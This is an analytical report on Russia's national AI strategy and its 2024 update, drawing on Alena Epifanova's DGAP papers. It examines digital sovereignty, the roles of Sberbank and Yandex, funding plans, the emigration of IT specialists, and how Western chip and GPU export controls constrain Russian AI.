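# Alena Epifanova on Russia's AI strategy and technology sovereignty

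## What did Russia's AI strategy promise, and how does Epifanova approach it?

Russia's National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence is the state's main plan for AI up to 2030. President Vladimir Putin approved it by decree in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. Its aims include better public services and a place for Russia among the world's leading AI powers, built as far as possible on Russian technology. The strategy is part of the Russian leadership's long effort to end the country's dependence on foreign digital technology and to control what Russians read and write online. Alena Epifanova, a political scientist in Berlin, has studied this wider policy.

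Epifanova works on Russian internet and technology policy at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). Her DGAP profile, *Alena Epifanova*, last updated in October 2023, lists her as a research fellow in the Center for Order and Governance in Eastern Europe, Russia, and Central Asia. She studied at the Free University of Berlin and at Altai State University in Russia. Most of her writing on Russian AI is in two DGAP papers. She wrote the first, *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (2022), with Philipp Dietrich, then a project assistant at the institute. They wanted to compare the Russian leadership's digital ambitions with its results and advise Germany and the EU on how to respond. The paper came out on 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She wrote the second, *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (2023), alone, and it came out on 5 June 2023. In it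 she asked whether Western sanctions had cut Russia off from Western technology, how far China would fill the gap, and whether isolation had made Russia more self-sufficient or more vulnerable.

Neither paper focuses on AI. The 2022 paper has a few paragraphs on it at the end of a discussion of innovation policy, and the 2023 paper covers information and communication technology as a whole. Epifanova mainly offers a way to read the AI strategy, as one more state programme trying to meet two aims that do not fit together well.

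### Two meanings of digital sovereignty

Epifanova and Dietrich argue that Russian officials benefit from keeping the term "digital sovereignty" vague, because this hides a wish for control behind a wish for independence. They therefore split the term in two. *Technology sovereignty* is a country's ability to produce its own digital technologies and use them for growth and international competition, without depending critically on others. A *sovereign internet* means state control over all information created and spread online within Russia's borders.

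Russia's slowing of Twitter in March 2021 is an example of the sovereign internet. A 2019 law had required internet providers to install equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines data as it crosses the network. Roskomnadzor, the state internet regulator, can use this equipment to slow or block a site without asking the provider. When Twitter refused to block certain posts, Roskomnadzor slowed the whole service, which worked fairly well but caused some unintended disruption.

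Aurora is a good case study in technology sovereignty. Russia's only mobile operating system, it is owned by the telecoms company Rostelecom and based on Sailfish, a Finnish product. Employees of Russian Railways and the postal service use it on work devices. It has almost no share of the open market, where Android and Apple's iOS together held 99.5 percent in December 2021. Epifanova and Dietrich still expected Aurora to survive because the state can order its employees to use it.

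Epifanova and Dietrich mainly argue that the leadership has put the sovereign internet first and that technology sovereignty has suffered as a result. A competitive IT sector needs economic freedom, foreign markets and specialists who want to stay, but a government preoccupied with its own security favours a closed circle of loyal companies and puts pressure on everyone else. Epifanova and Dietrich trace the choice to 2012, when Putin returned to the presidency amid mass protests. They argue that real diversification of the economy would have created independent people with money and power, and that he did not take that risk.

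Part of their evidence is weaker than they make it sound. They take the contrast between effective censorship and poor results in hardware as confirmation of the state's priorities. But throttling a website is far easier than building a computer industry, and they themselves call replacing all foreign technology almost impossible in the short and medium term. A government with the opposite priorities might have produced much the same contrast. Their example of 5G mobile networks is more persuasive because the state had a choice. The security services occupy the frequencies best suited to 5G, from 3.4 to 3.8 GHz, and will not release them for commercial use, which leaves operators with a band where equipment costs more and construction takes longer.

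### The strategy of 2019

Putin signed Decree No. 490, with the strategy attached, on 10 October 2019. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy defined AI broadly as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and can match or exceed the results of human intellectual work on specific tasks. The set includes infrastructure, software and data handling. The strategy also distinguished "weak" AI, which solves narrow problems, from "strong" or general AI, which could think and adapt as a person does. It made strong AI an aim of state-supported basic research three years before ChatGPT was released.

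Everyone who carries out the strategy must follow seven principles: human rights, security, transparency, technological sovereignty, close links between research and industry, thrift, and competition among Russian organisations. Technological sovereignty means a "necessary level" of self-sufficiency, reached in part through the "predominant use of domestic artificial intelligence technologies". Predominant use leaves room for foreign products, and the drafters did not define the necessary level. The definition is narrower than Epifanova and Dietrich's, which includes the ability to compete abroad. The strategy covers that ambition elsewhere, however, by calling for Russian AI to take a significant share of the world market.

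The goals come in two stages.

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Significantly more articles, citations, registered results and practical applications | No separate milestone |
| Software | Open-source AI libraries by Russian specialists in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms, available to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
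| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Russian microprocessors widely on sale at home and abroad; specialised data centres that run on them |
| Staff | Significantly more specialists; attractive pay and conditions | World-class degree programmes; an end to the shortage of specialists |
| Law | The legal conditions that the strategy needs | A flexible system of regulation that protects public safety |

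The measures for reaching these goals are fairly conventional. The state was to support the design and production of fast, energy-efficient processors, help acquire the intellectual property they require, and give developers and scientists preferential access to computing capacity. To find staff, it was to improve the teaching of mathematics and science and recruit foreign experts and Russians working abroad with competitive salaries and simpler immigration rules. Researchers were to get long-term priority funding and be evaluated on more than their number of publications.

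The strategy's provisions on data involve both kinds of sovereignty. It calls for public platforms that hold speech, medical, weather, industrial and video surveillance data, which any AI developer would welcome. It also calls for laws that keep data primarily on Russian territory and give public authorities priority access to them. Epifanova and Dietrich do not discuss this passage, but they think Russia's 2014 law on storing citizens' personal data inside the country is meant to give the security services access, not to protect privacy. By the same reasoning, the platforms could serve state control just as well as AI development.

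The decree committed money only in general terms. Putin instructed the government to provide for the strategy in each draft budget from 2020 to 2030 and to set up a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence". The related changes to the national digital programme were due by 15 December 2019. The strategy lists the permitted sources of finance, including the state budget, state-owned companies and private investors, but does not specify an amount.

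Most of the goals, such as "significantly more" articles or specialists, have no numbers either. CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), a commentary published the month of the decree, criticized the plan for lacking concrete deadlines, a budget and enforcement mechanisms, and noted that nobody had disclosed who led the government commission responsible for it. The point about deadlines seems a little harsh, since the strategy set two target years and ordered the government to write an action plan with target values for each indicator. The other criticisms hold for the text as Putin signed it. In February 2026, he created a presidential commission on AI to improve coordination among federal bodies, the central bank and the regions, as TASS reported in *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*.

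### Why the hardware goal was the hardest

The most demanding promise in the table is the one about microprocessors. A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has a small number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly. Training a neural network, however, takes a vast number of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally a chip for drawing images, has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these calculations at the same time, so it finishes the job much faster. The 2019 strategy credited GPUs with helping to make neural networks practical. Large models need GPUs in great numbers. *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article on Russian supercomputer plans, puts a machine with 10,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips on a similar scale to the one used to train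 ChatGPT.

Chip design and chip manufacturing are separate businesses, often based in different countries. Designers choose an architecture, which includes the set of instructions the chip can execute, and work out the circuits. They can license an architecture, invent one or use an open one for free. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon with photolithography machines, which use light to draw extremely fine patterns. Smaller transistors make a chip more powerful, but fewer companies can manufacture it.

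Russia had companies that could design processors but lacked the factories to make them. Epifanova and Dietrich describe two processor families. Baikal Electronics licensed its architecture from the British company ARM, while the Moscow firm MCST developed its own, called Elbrus. Both relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce the chips. TSMC in turn bought machines from Europe, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment for the most advanced processors. A plan to produce Elbrus at Mikron, Russia's largest microelectronics manufacturer, failed; Mikron makes chips for products like bank cards and radio tags. In late 2021, Baikal was receiving about 5,000 processors a month from TSMC. The strategy had promised parity with the rest of the world by 2024, but outside assessments put the performance of Baikal's processors at roughly the level of cheap Intel chips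 from 2017, meant for light office work.

These are all CPUs. Epifanova and Dietrich did not examine GPUs, so their findings apply to AI only indirectly. But the weak point they identified also applies to GPUs, since those used to train large models need an advanced factory too. A chip with a Russian name, or even a Russian architecture, is weak evidence of technology sovereignty if a foreign supplier can stop making it. Six weeks after the invasion, with the first export controls in force, Epifanova wrote in *Russia's Technological Isolation* (2022), a DGAP commentary, that Russia had not achieved technological sovereignty.

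### The update of February 2024

The strategy's own terms called for amendment every three years, so a revision was due in autumn 2022. Putin signed it on 15 February 2024 as Decree No. 124. According to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, he had announced the revision in November 2023, called for broader research on generative AI and large language models, and asked for a mechanism to give Russian scientists access to the country's supercomputers. The changes include a new definition of large generative models, according to DataGuidance's legal news summary *Russia*.

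The amendments ran to about 40 pages, and TASS quoted from them the day after the signing. Their tone is less confident than the 2019 text's. The drafters blamed "unfriendly" countries for restricting access to AI technologies, and wrote that the events of 2022 and 2023 had created new challenges, including a lack of data processing capacity, underdeveloped domestic AI products, and shortages of skilled staff and innovative research. The original strategy had aimed to improve hardware, staffing and research by 2024.

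The update also sets numerical targets with a baseline, which the first version lacked. TASS reported three of them from the decree. Others, including one for investment in AI, appear in Gateway to Russia's article *How AI is developing in Russia*. These deserve more caution because the site promotes the country to foreign readers.

| Measure | 2022 | 2030 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI services sold per year | 12 billion roubles | at least 60 billion roubles | TASS |
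| University graduates in AI per year | 3,000 | 15,500 | TASS |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | at least 80% | TASS |
| Economic sectors ready for AI | 12% | up to 95% | Gateway to Russia |
| Contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | about 11.2 trillion roubles | Gateway to Russia |

The GDP figure of 11.2 trillion roubles is a best-case total for several years, so comparing it with a figure for 2022 alone makes the increase look steeper than it is. In September 2023 the office of Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister in charge of technology, gave the same amount as the total additional growth by 2030, and only on the assumption of "maximum investments" over five years, as TASS reported in *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*.

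Adoption has a similar problem, because a sector can be "ready" for AI without using it. Chernyshenko used the same percentage for a more demanding goal, saying that 95 percent of companies would integrate AI into their operations, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. He also promised support and preferential access to computing power for about 5,000 organisations.

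Public figures are scarcest for compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* lists the capacity of supercomputers on Russian territory among the official indicators but gives no amount, and neither does TASS's summary of the decree's main figures. The targets in the table concern sales, graduates, public trust, readiness for AI and GDP, and Russia could meet all of them with foreign chips.

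Epifanova's two papers predate the update, so they contain no judgment on it. In 2023 Epifanova wrote, citing a report in the newspaper *Kommersant*, that in late 2022 Russia had given up its plan for internationally competitive advanced technology, and that the state was reduced to copying what already existed abroad. A year later Putin signed the update, which set fivefold growth targets for AI. These targets are compatible with Epifanova's claim if they are mostly about using AI at home, as most of the published ones are. But the update also calls for more innovative research, and Putin wanted Russian scientists to work on large language models, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of copying alone.

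## Who drives Russian AI, and are the money, people and institutions sufficient?

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is state-owned and drafted the national AI strategy. In their 2022 DGAP paper, Epifanova and Dietrich name it as one of the main actors behind both the strategy and the development of Russian AI. They think that who drives AI in Russia probably matters more than the official funding figures. Under its president, Herman Gref, Sberbank has used its capital and enormous stock of customer data to expand into food delivery, e-commerce, cloud computing and digital healthcare. It needs AI for these businesses and is ready to pay for it. It can also count on support from the state, which sees possible military uses for AI.

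Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020), in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, explain how Sberbank, a state-owned bank, came to write government policy on AI. In early 2019 the government told state-owned companies to draft road maps for a set of digital technologies. The defence conglomerate Rostec took 5G, the nuclear company Rosatom took quantum computing, and Sberbank took AI. No Rostec subsidiary competed for the AI road map. Sberbank then prepared the national strategy and the federal project for carrying it out. Its head, Gref, had a reputation for using technology to turn a sluggish Soviet-era bureaucracy into an efficient company, and the Kremlin trusted his loyalty.

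Petrella and colleagues add, without direct evidence, that some Kremlin officials may have picked Sberbank to stop the security services and the military from dominating AI. If so, the leadership was more divided over control of it than Epifanova and Dietrich's account suggests.

The arrangement suited Sberbank. More than 20 percent of the road map's budget was for the bank's own operations, and Petrella and colleagues think the bank would probably have made many of these investments anyway. The October 2019 version allotted 35 percent of the money to decision-making systems, which are clearly useful to a lender, and 11 percent to advanced AI methods.

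### Yandex

Yandex, Russia's biggest technology company, was the more obvious candidate to lead. In 2020 its voice assistant, Alice, had 77 percent of the Russian market, and its driverless cars had covered two million miles, a tenth of the distance Google's Waymo had covered. Petrella and colleagues argue that the Kremlin's distrust kept Yandex out of national planning. The company was private and registered in the Netherlands, and Putin had insinuated that the Americans on its board were agents of foreign influence. In 2019 a bill in parliament would have capped foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20 percent. That November Yandex agreed to set up a foundation to represent the Kremlin's interests, with two seats on the board and the power to block any sale of more than 10 percent of the shares. Parliament then dropped the bill. Epifanova and Dietrich describe the result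 as indirect state control over the company's strategic decisions.

Petrella and colleagues overstate a little when they call Yandex "sidelined". Yandex reportedly contributed to the national strategy, and it joined the AI-Russia Alliance, an industry group Gref announced in November 2019. The best evidence they offer is that Yandex did not apply to write any of the road maps. That could reflect a bad relationship with the Kremlin, but Yandex might also have seen little benefit in writing a government plan.

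Yandex's ownership changed in 2024, when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors, kept several international operations and took the name Nebius. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, notes that Nebius later signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. The Kremlin no longer has to worry about Yandex's foreign shareholders, but Russia has lost the part of the company that won this contract.

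Yandex also seems to have become Sberbank's partner in lobbying. In March 2026 the Russian news site www1.ru (2026) cited a report by the business outlet RBC that the two companies had asked the authorities for either 400 billion roubles a year for an investment programme or 450 billion roubles for a data centre that several companies could use. The authorities were not ready to pay and instead discussed tax incentives and measures to stimulate demand.

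### What the funding figures cover

Funding figures for Russian AI are easy to misread because they cover different payers and periods. Petrella and colleagues traced the plans of 2019 and 2020. The current federal figure is from RIA Novosti's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026), and Gref gave Sberbank's figures in Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025).

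| Plan | Roubles | Period | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI road map, October 2019 | 392 billion | 2020–2024 | 57 billion federal, 335 billion from other sources |
| AI road map, February 2020 | 244 billion | to 2024 | 91 billion federal, 152 billion from other sources |
| Federal AI project, original proposal | 90.5 billion | to 2024 | Federal money only |
| Federal AI project, approved August 2020 | 29.4 billion | to 2024 | Federal money only |
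| Federal AI project, draft budget | 35.2 billion | 2027–2029 | Federal money only |
| Sberbank's AI investment | 600 billion | 2024–2026 | The bank's own spending, nearly all on generative AI |

Epifanova and Dietrich write that Russia "will spend" 244 billion roubles, about $3.3 billion at the time, on AI through 2024 under a proposed road map. The federal budget was to provide only 37 percent of this. Sberbank offered more, 112 billion roubles, about half of it for AI in its own business. The February 2020 revision had raised the federal contribution but more than halved the amount expected from other sources.

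This matters for Epifanova and Dietrich's comparison with other countries. They write that the sum was far below American and Chinese funding but comparable to that of Britain and Germany, citing a Carnegie Moscow Center commentary in the footnotes of the DGAP (2022) edition. At their exchange rate, the federal part is only about $1.2 billion. The comparison works if the British and German totals also include what companies spend on themselves, which they do not discuss.

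The federal AI project was separate from the road map, although its original budget of 90.5 billion roubles was close to the road map's 91 billion. During the pandemic, the government cut the project's budget by two thirds before approving it, and within weeks proposed only 16.5 billion for 2021 to 2023. Epifanova and Dietrich mention "significant cuts" to the federal programme just before they give the road map's total, which makes the two easy to confuse. All these sums are plans, and the cuts show that plans are a poor guide to how much money eventually arrives. Petrella and colleagues expected cuts to the road map as well.

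In the draft budget for 2027 to 2029, federal funding for the AI project rises from 8.7 billion roubles in the first year to 13.6 billion in the last. Vedomosti's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) reports that the authorities may raise the project's budget by 60 percent, with priority for the use of Russian neural networks across the economy. CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026) gives a much larger figure for the same three years, more than 470 billion roubles, but this covers the whole national project on the "data economy" rather than AI specifically.

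The internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, is to receive 99 billion roubles, according to CNews' *Как власти потратят триллион на ИТ, медиа и связь* (2026). The AI project gets about a third as much. This is only weak evidence that the state values control more than technology, because Roskomnadzor is an entire agency while the AI project is one programme, and the state also supports AI through the companies it owns.

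Sberbank is the clearest case of such support. Gref put its AI investment at just over 100 billion roubles in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and planned 350 billion for 2026. A bank's investment in its own products cannot replace public funding for universities or small companies. Still, sums this large bear out Epifanova and Dietrich's advice to look at the actors first.

It is harder to judge whether the money is well spent. Gref admitted that investments in generative AI were not yet paying off. He also said that AI as a whole would bring Sberbank 1.4 trillion roubles of income over 2024 and 2025. Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025) reports his forecast of an "overall effect" of 550 billion for 2026. Either the benefits are shrinking or the two figures measure different things. Sberbank and Yandex have also asked the state for 400 billion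 roubles a year, which suggests they do not think their own funds are sufficient.

### How political control could harm innovation

Epifanova and Dietrich say that the government allocates too little to digital development, but they mainly argue that the political system would hold back innovation even if the budget were larger.

Epifanova's argument starts from the priority that Russia's leadership gives to control. Security officials want to supervise the digital sector, and businessmen close to the Kremlin want to profit from it, so both gain when a trusted owner takes over a successful company. In December 2021 firms tied to the state gas company Gazprom and to Yuri Kovalchuk, one of Putin's closest allies, took over VK, Russia's largest social media platform. The son of Putin's first deputy chief of staff became its chief executive. The state also protects favoured companies from competition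 by steering public contracts to them and making sellers preinstall Russian software on phones and computers. Protected companies have less reason to improve their products, and smaller independent ones struggle to enter the market. Some of these smaller firms, and many specialists, move abroad, which leaves Russia with fewer people and companies that could produce something new.

There are examples of most of these steps. Nginx, Luxoft, Parallels and Telegram, all with Russian founders, moved their headquarters abroad or were sold to Western buyers. ABBYY, another software company, transferred the rights to most of its products to its American entities. Kiselev reports that VK's shares lost more than 80 percent of their value in the five years to July 2026, despite state support and a lack of competition. He attributes the fall partly to the war, sanctions and emigration, so it does not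 show how much the takeover contributed.

The government's digital programmes also did badly. Epifanova had already made this point in *Digital Sovereignty on Paper* (2020), a post for the blog of the Wilson Center's Kennan Institute. The "Digital Economy" programme of 2017, she wrote, had missed its own indicators, repeatedly postponed deadlines and lost funding several times. Its information infrastructure project had met one of its ten goals for the second quarter of 2020. But she put more weight on the years Russia had gone without a strategy or enough investment. Technology attracted far less capital than oil and gas, and she thought tax cuts and 21.4 billion roubles for 5G could never close a gap that other countries had opened over decades.

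By 2022 the explanation had become more political. Epifanova and Dietrich write that Russia deliberately missed many chances in order to preserve authoritarian power. They see no clear explanation for the programme's underperformance, but presume that massive state investment no longer suits a digital economy.

They also report that Russia spent a little over 1 percent of GDP on research and development in 2020, compared with 2 percent or slightly more in China and nearly 3 percent in the United States and Germany. Innovative products made up 6 percent of output, although the target for 2020 was 25 percent.

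Epifanova and Dietrich date Putin's turn towards control to 2012, but they also write that research spending and the share of innovative products had hardly changed in ten years. Kiselev likewise finds that research spending as a share of GDP has barely moved since 2010. If both measures were already low before 2012, the turn towards control can explain why they did not improve, but probably not why they were low to begin with.

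### Are there enough specialists?

Epifanova and Dietrich cite a November 2021 survey in which 53 percent of IT students said they wanted to leave Russia, mainly for a higher standard of living. Their first choice was the United States. The survey is good evidence of a staffing problem, but weaker evidence that censorship or political pressure caused it. Pay alone could explain much of the wish to leave, since Russian developers earned about a quarter as much as American ones, according to Petrella and colleagues. The survey also doesn't show how many students actually left.

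Many IT specialists left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, though Epifanova writes in her 2023 paper that the exact number is difficult to assess. She cites Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, who said that about 100,000 had gone, and independent estimates of up to a quarter of the country's 1.7 million IT specialists, or about 425,000. Neither figure counts AI specialists separately. The shortage that followed was worst among middle and senior staff, which suggests that the most experienced people were the most likely to leave. For AI this could matter more than the total, because a small number of people can train a large model if they know how.

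Universities have been producing more AI graduates. The federal AI project planned for 2,434 in 2022, up from 650 in 2019. The updated strategy of 2024 gives a 2022 figure of 3,000, so if both documents count in the same way, Russia beat its target, which is a success for a state programme. However, new graduates cannot quickly replace senior engineers.

### What Russia has in its favour

Epifanova and Dietrich credit Russia with skilled specialists, a strong tradition in mathematics and successful internet companies, and think it could develop its own AI for certain niches and regions. They write that Russian publications on AI and robotics grew by 3.6 percent a year between 2011 and 2019 and call this one of the fastest rates in the world, which is surprising for such a modest number. The AI alliance's website reported in *Sberbank Summarized the Company’s Research Activities in 2025* (2026)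 that the bank and its partners had published 440 scientific papers in a year and that the bank had obtained more than 100 patents. These totals are the company's own and do not measure quality.

The most concrete sign of progress in the 2022 paper is that Russia had seven of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers in November 2021, up from three not long before. This put it among the top ten countries by number, though China had 173 and the United States 149. The owners of the Russian machines included Yandex, Sberbank, the telecoms company MTS and Moscow State University. A count of machines is a rough measure, because it gives the same weight to the first and the five-hundredth, and the ranking tests how fast they solve linear equations, not how well they train neural networks. The seven also relied on imported technology, so they showed that Russian companies could buy and run advanced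 equipment, but not that they could keep buying it. In Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (2025), Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, called it an achievement that Russia was one of seven countries with home-grown AI, but he expected it to fall further behind the leaders in computing.

The niche that Epifanova and Dietrich foresaw exists. Kiselev describes GigaChat, Sberbank's family of language models, as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He sees this as a sign of failure, but a model that works well for Russian ministries could still be useful to the state even if nobody abroad buys it.

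### Control, institutions or regulation?

Kiselev reaches much the same verdict as Epifanova and Dietrich but offers a broader explanation. He accepts that the war, sanctions and emigration have widened the gap, but sees weak institutions as the deeper cause. He recalls a panel session that Sberbank held at the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum in 2016, where he thinks the most astute response came from Loren Graham, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Graham said that Russia had often developed new technologies but had always failed to commercialise them. He blamed weak property rights and the lack of political competition and independent courts.

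On this account, entrepreneurs hold back because a well-connected rival or official could take their business once it succeeds. Kiselev points to Iran, where local versions of Amazon and Uber flourished under sanctions in the 2010s until members of the elite expropriated them. He also argues that Russian founders do well under better institutions, citing Nebius in the Netherlands and the digital bank Plata in Latin America. He selected these successes and does not say how many emigrant companies failed. He himself mentions that the online marketplaces Avito, Wildberries and Ozon became profitable inside Russia.

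The two explanations overlap, since Epifanova and Dietrich also think that diversifying the economy would have required property rights and the rule of law. But if censorship and security policy were the main obstacle, a more relaxed leadership could improve matters fairly soon, whereas building courts that can protect a company from the state would take much longer. The flat research figures since 2010 fit Kiselev's explanation somewhat better.

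China is a problem for both arguments. Kiselev writes that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, yet he names DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, as one of the products transforming the world economy. Strict control of information has not stopped China from becoming a leader in AI either. Epifanova makes a better version of the argument in her 2020 post, where she groups China with the United States and Europe as places where competitive private companies had developed technology for decades with political support from their governments. In Russia, the government treated its strongest private technology company as a risk. This distrust of successful private firms seems to do more damage than authoritarian rule itself. Control has also not made Russia independent. In *Russia's new digital authoritarianism*, a briefing paper for the Finnish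 Institute of International Affairs, Zavadskaya (2026) finds that the country's digital infrastructure increasingly depends on external supply chains even as internal control grows.

Sberbank and its partners have pressed for lighter regulation instead. According to Petrella and colleagues, the AI alliance produced little visible cooperation but successfully lobbied for "regulatory sandboxes", which relax certain laws so that companies can test new technologies. These became available in January 2021. The idea is sensible as far as it goes, because developers of driverless cars or medical software cannot improve products they are legally barred from testing. It would also help explain how AI companies could advance in a country that restricts so much else. But the state grants these exceptions, and they do not protect a company if officials later want a seat on its board.

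## How do sanctions limit the chips and computing power available to Russian AI?

Before the invasion, Russia relied on foreign companies for almost every major part of a computer. TSMC manufactured its Baikal and Elbrus processors, and the Russian chipmaker Mikron could not take TSMC's place. Baikal also needed a licence from ARM. Epifanova and Dietrich noted in their 2022 DGAP paper that Russia made no memory chips or storage drives either.

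In a third project, Rostec and the computer maker Yadro planned a processor for schools, universities and hospitals by 2025. It used RISC-V, an open architecture, so it did not need a licence from ARM, but it still required an advanced factory. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means smaller transistors. The design called for 12 nanometres, which no Russian factory could produce.

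### How the Foreign Direct Product Rule works

Export controls normally cover goods that leave a country's own territory. The American Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to goods that companies make abroad with listed US technology, software or equipment. In her 2023 paper, Epifanova calls it the most sweeping of the new controls. The United States had used it only once before 2022, against the Chinese company Huawei, and Russia was the first whole country it targeted. A Baikal processor shows how the rule works:

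1. Baikal Electronics designs the processor in Russia and orders it from TSMC's factory in Taiwan.
2. TSMC makes the chip with American tools and software, as nearly every manufacturer of advanced chips does.
3. The chip has never been in the United States, but the American technology used to make it brings it under US export control.
4. TSMC knows that the chip is going to Russia, so it needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce.
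5. The department has a general "policy of denial" for such licences, with a few exceptions for purposes like flight safety and humanitarian aid.
6. If TSMC ships the chip anyway, it risks American penalties.

According to Urusov's *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (2023), TSMC stopped supplying its Russian customers almost immediately after the invasion. In June 2022 Taiwan added its own limits, which among other things bar the export to Russia of chips with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz. That covers practically any modern processor. Rostec's school processor, for example, was supposed to run 80 times as fast.

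In May 2022 Britain also put Baikal under sanctions, which stopped ARM from serving the company or taking its money. Baikal kept its existing licences, but Urusov writes that it could not get new ones for its next generation of chips, and that hardly any factory would make those chips without a licence because of the patents. MCST avoided this problem because it owns the Elbrus architecture, but it still lost its manufacturer.

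Switching to another manufacturer is slow, even if one is willing to make the chips. Each manufacturer has its own design rules, so adapting a chip designed for TSMC is only slightly easier than developing a new one.

The EU and 36 other countries promised controls similar to those of the United States, which in return exempted them from the rule. Epifanova sees a weakness on the European side, because the EU agrees on restrictions jointly but leaves each member state to enforce them.

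### The loss of GPUs

For AI, the supply of GPUs matters more than the supply of Baikal and Elbrus processors. The two leading GPU suppliers, the American companies Nvidia and AMD, suspended their business with Russia soon after the invasion, and Nvidia later ended all its activities there. At the end of August 2022, the US government also began to require licences to export Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI250 and any future GPU that matched the A100 to Russia or China.

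Epifanova gives the example of Yandex, whose supercomputers used Nvidia chips for its voice assistant Alice, its cloud platform and the translation of foreign-language video. The company kept the chips it had but could no longer simply order more.

The restrictions hurt more because Russian companies started late. Mironenko explains in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that they began serious work on language models only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. By then the licence requirement was already in force, and nobody had stocked up on GPUs that cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. Developers could not rent them in Russia, and the Western providers had left. A company that had foreseen the boom could have bought thousands of GPUs legally in 2021.

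### Did the sanctions work?

In 2023, Epifanova argued that sanctions did limit the chips and computing power available to Russian AI, but not in the way Western governments had assumed. She cites a project affiliated with the Kyiv School of Economics, which found that only 10 of 192 foreign IT companies had fully left Russia, although 55 percent had stopped or suspended their business there. Microsoft, for instance, halted new sales but kept servicing the software it had already sold.

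Despite its isolation, Russia continued to seek foreign products. The government legalised parallel imports, which let companies bring in foreign goods without the rights holder's permission, and prepared rules for using foreign software against the producer's will. In 2023, Russian media reported that an unknown company would import 40,000 Ericsson and Nokia base stations, enough to meet the needs of two major mobile operators for about a year. The operators would still depend on the same European manufacturers, but without their support. Epifanova argues that such workarounds made Russia more vulnerable because it came to rely on opaque suppliers, second-hand equipment, and software with security risks.

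Epifanova also takes Russia's retreat from its technology goals in late 2022 as proof that the loss of access hurt. Sanctions probably contributed a great deal to the retreat, but the government was also paying for a war and losing specialists, and some of its goals were unrealistic from the start. For example, Russia was very unlikely to match the world's best processors by 2024, even with TSMC's help.

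In 2023, Epifanova forecast that a complete switch to domestic technology, or to technology from third countries, would take at least five to ten years, "if such a change is feasible at all". That means 2028 at the earliest. She does not show how she arrived at the range, and it concerns the whole economy rather than AI. She also declares that Putin's ambition to make Russia a technological power has failed, although she says elsewhere that it is too early to grasp the full impact of the sanctions. The second claim was safer because the war had lasted only 15 months.

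### Many chips, few advanced ones

By late 2022, according to the 2023 paper, Russia was again importing nearly as many microchips and chip components per month as before the war, more than half of them from China. This seems to contradict Epifanova's conclusion, since it is not obvious how the sanctions could have worked if imports had nearly recovered.

Total chip imports include very different kinds of chips. The chips in washing machines, bank cards and cars are mostly cheap and easy to find. Training a large language model takes thousands of top-end GPUs, which only a few companies design and which sellers can trace more easily. A country can therefore import its usual number of chips and still be short of the ones that matter most for AI. Urusov saw a similar split in mid-2023, when processors for ordinary computers were still largely available in Russia but server equipment had become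 much harder to find.

Dąbrowska (2024) was more sceptical of the sanctions. In *How Russia is Trying to Take the Sting out of Western Technological Sanctions*, she wrote that they had had limited success and that much of Russia's military production still relied on Western technology. But her view on advanced technology was close to Epifanova's, since she expected Russia to obtain it only through parallel imports or, in some cases, cooperation with China.

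Epifanova's argument that the GPU shortage would limit the spread of AI in both the civilian and the military sector is weaker for the military, because using a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. According to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Russia's V2U reconnaissance drone uses a small Nvidia module to navigate without GPS. Such modules are much easier to smuggle than a supercomputer. The sanctions have done more to limit the training of large models than the use of AI in weapons.

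CNews reported in July 2026 that the Russian server market had grown by 30 percent in a year, to 180 billion roubles, although the number of servers sold had not changed. The increase came from steep rises in the prices of memory and solid-state drives. Russia could not make these components, as Epifanova and Dietrich had noted, so Russian buyers had to pay whatever foreign producers and middlemen charged.

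### How many GPUs has Russia obtained?

The 2023 paper describes high-end chips as "unavailable" to Russia, which was too strong. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) quotes an unnamed expert with close ties to Sberbank's AI team, who said the bank had accumulated about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which published the article, could not confirm the number, and a count of GPUs does not show how powerful they are.

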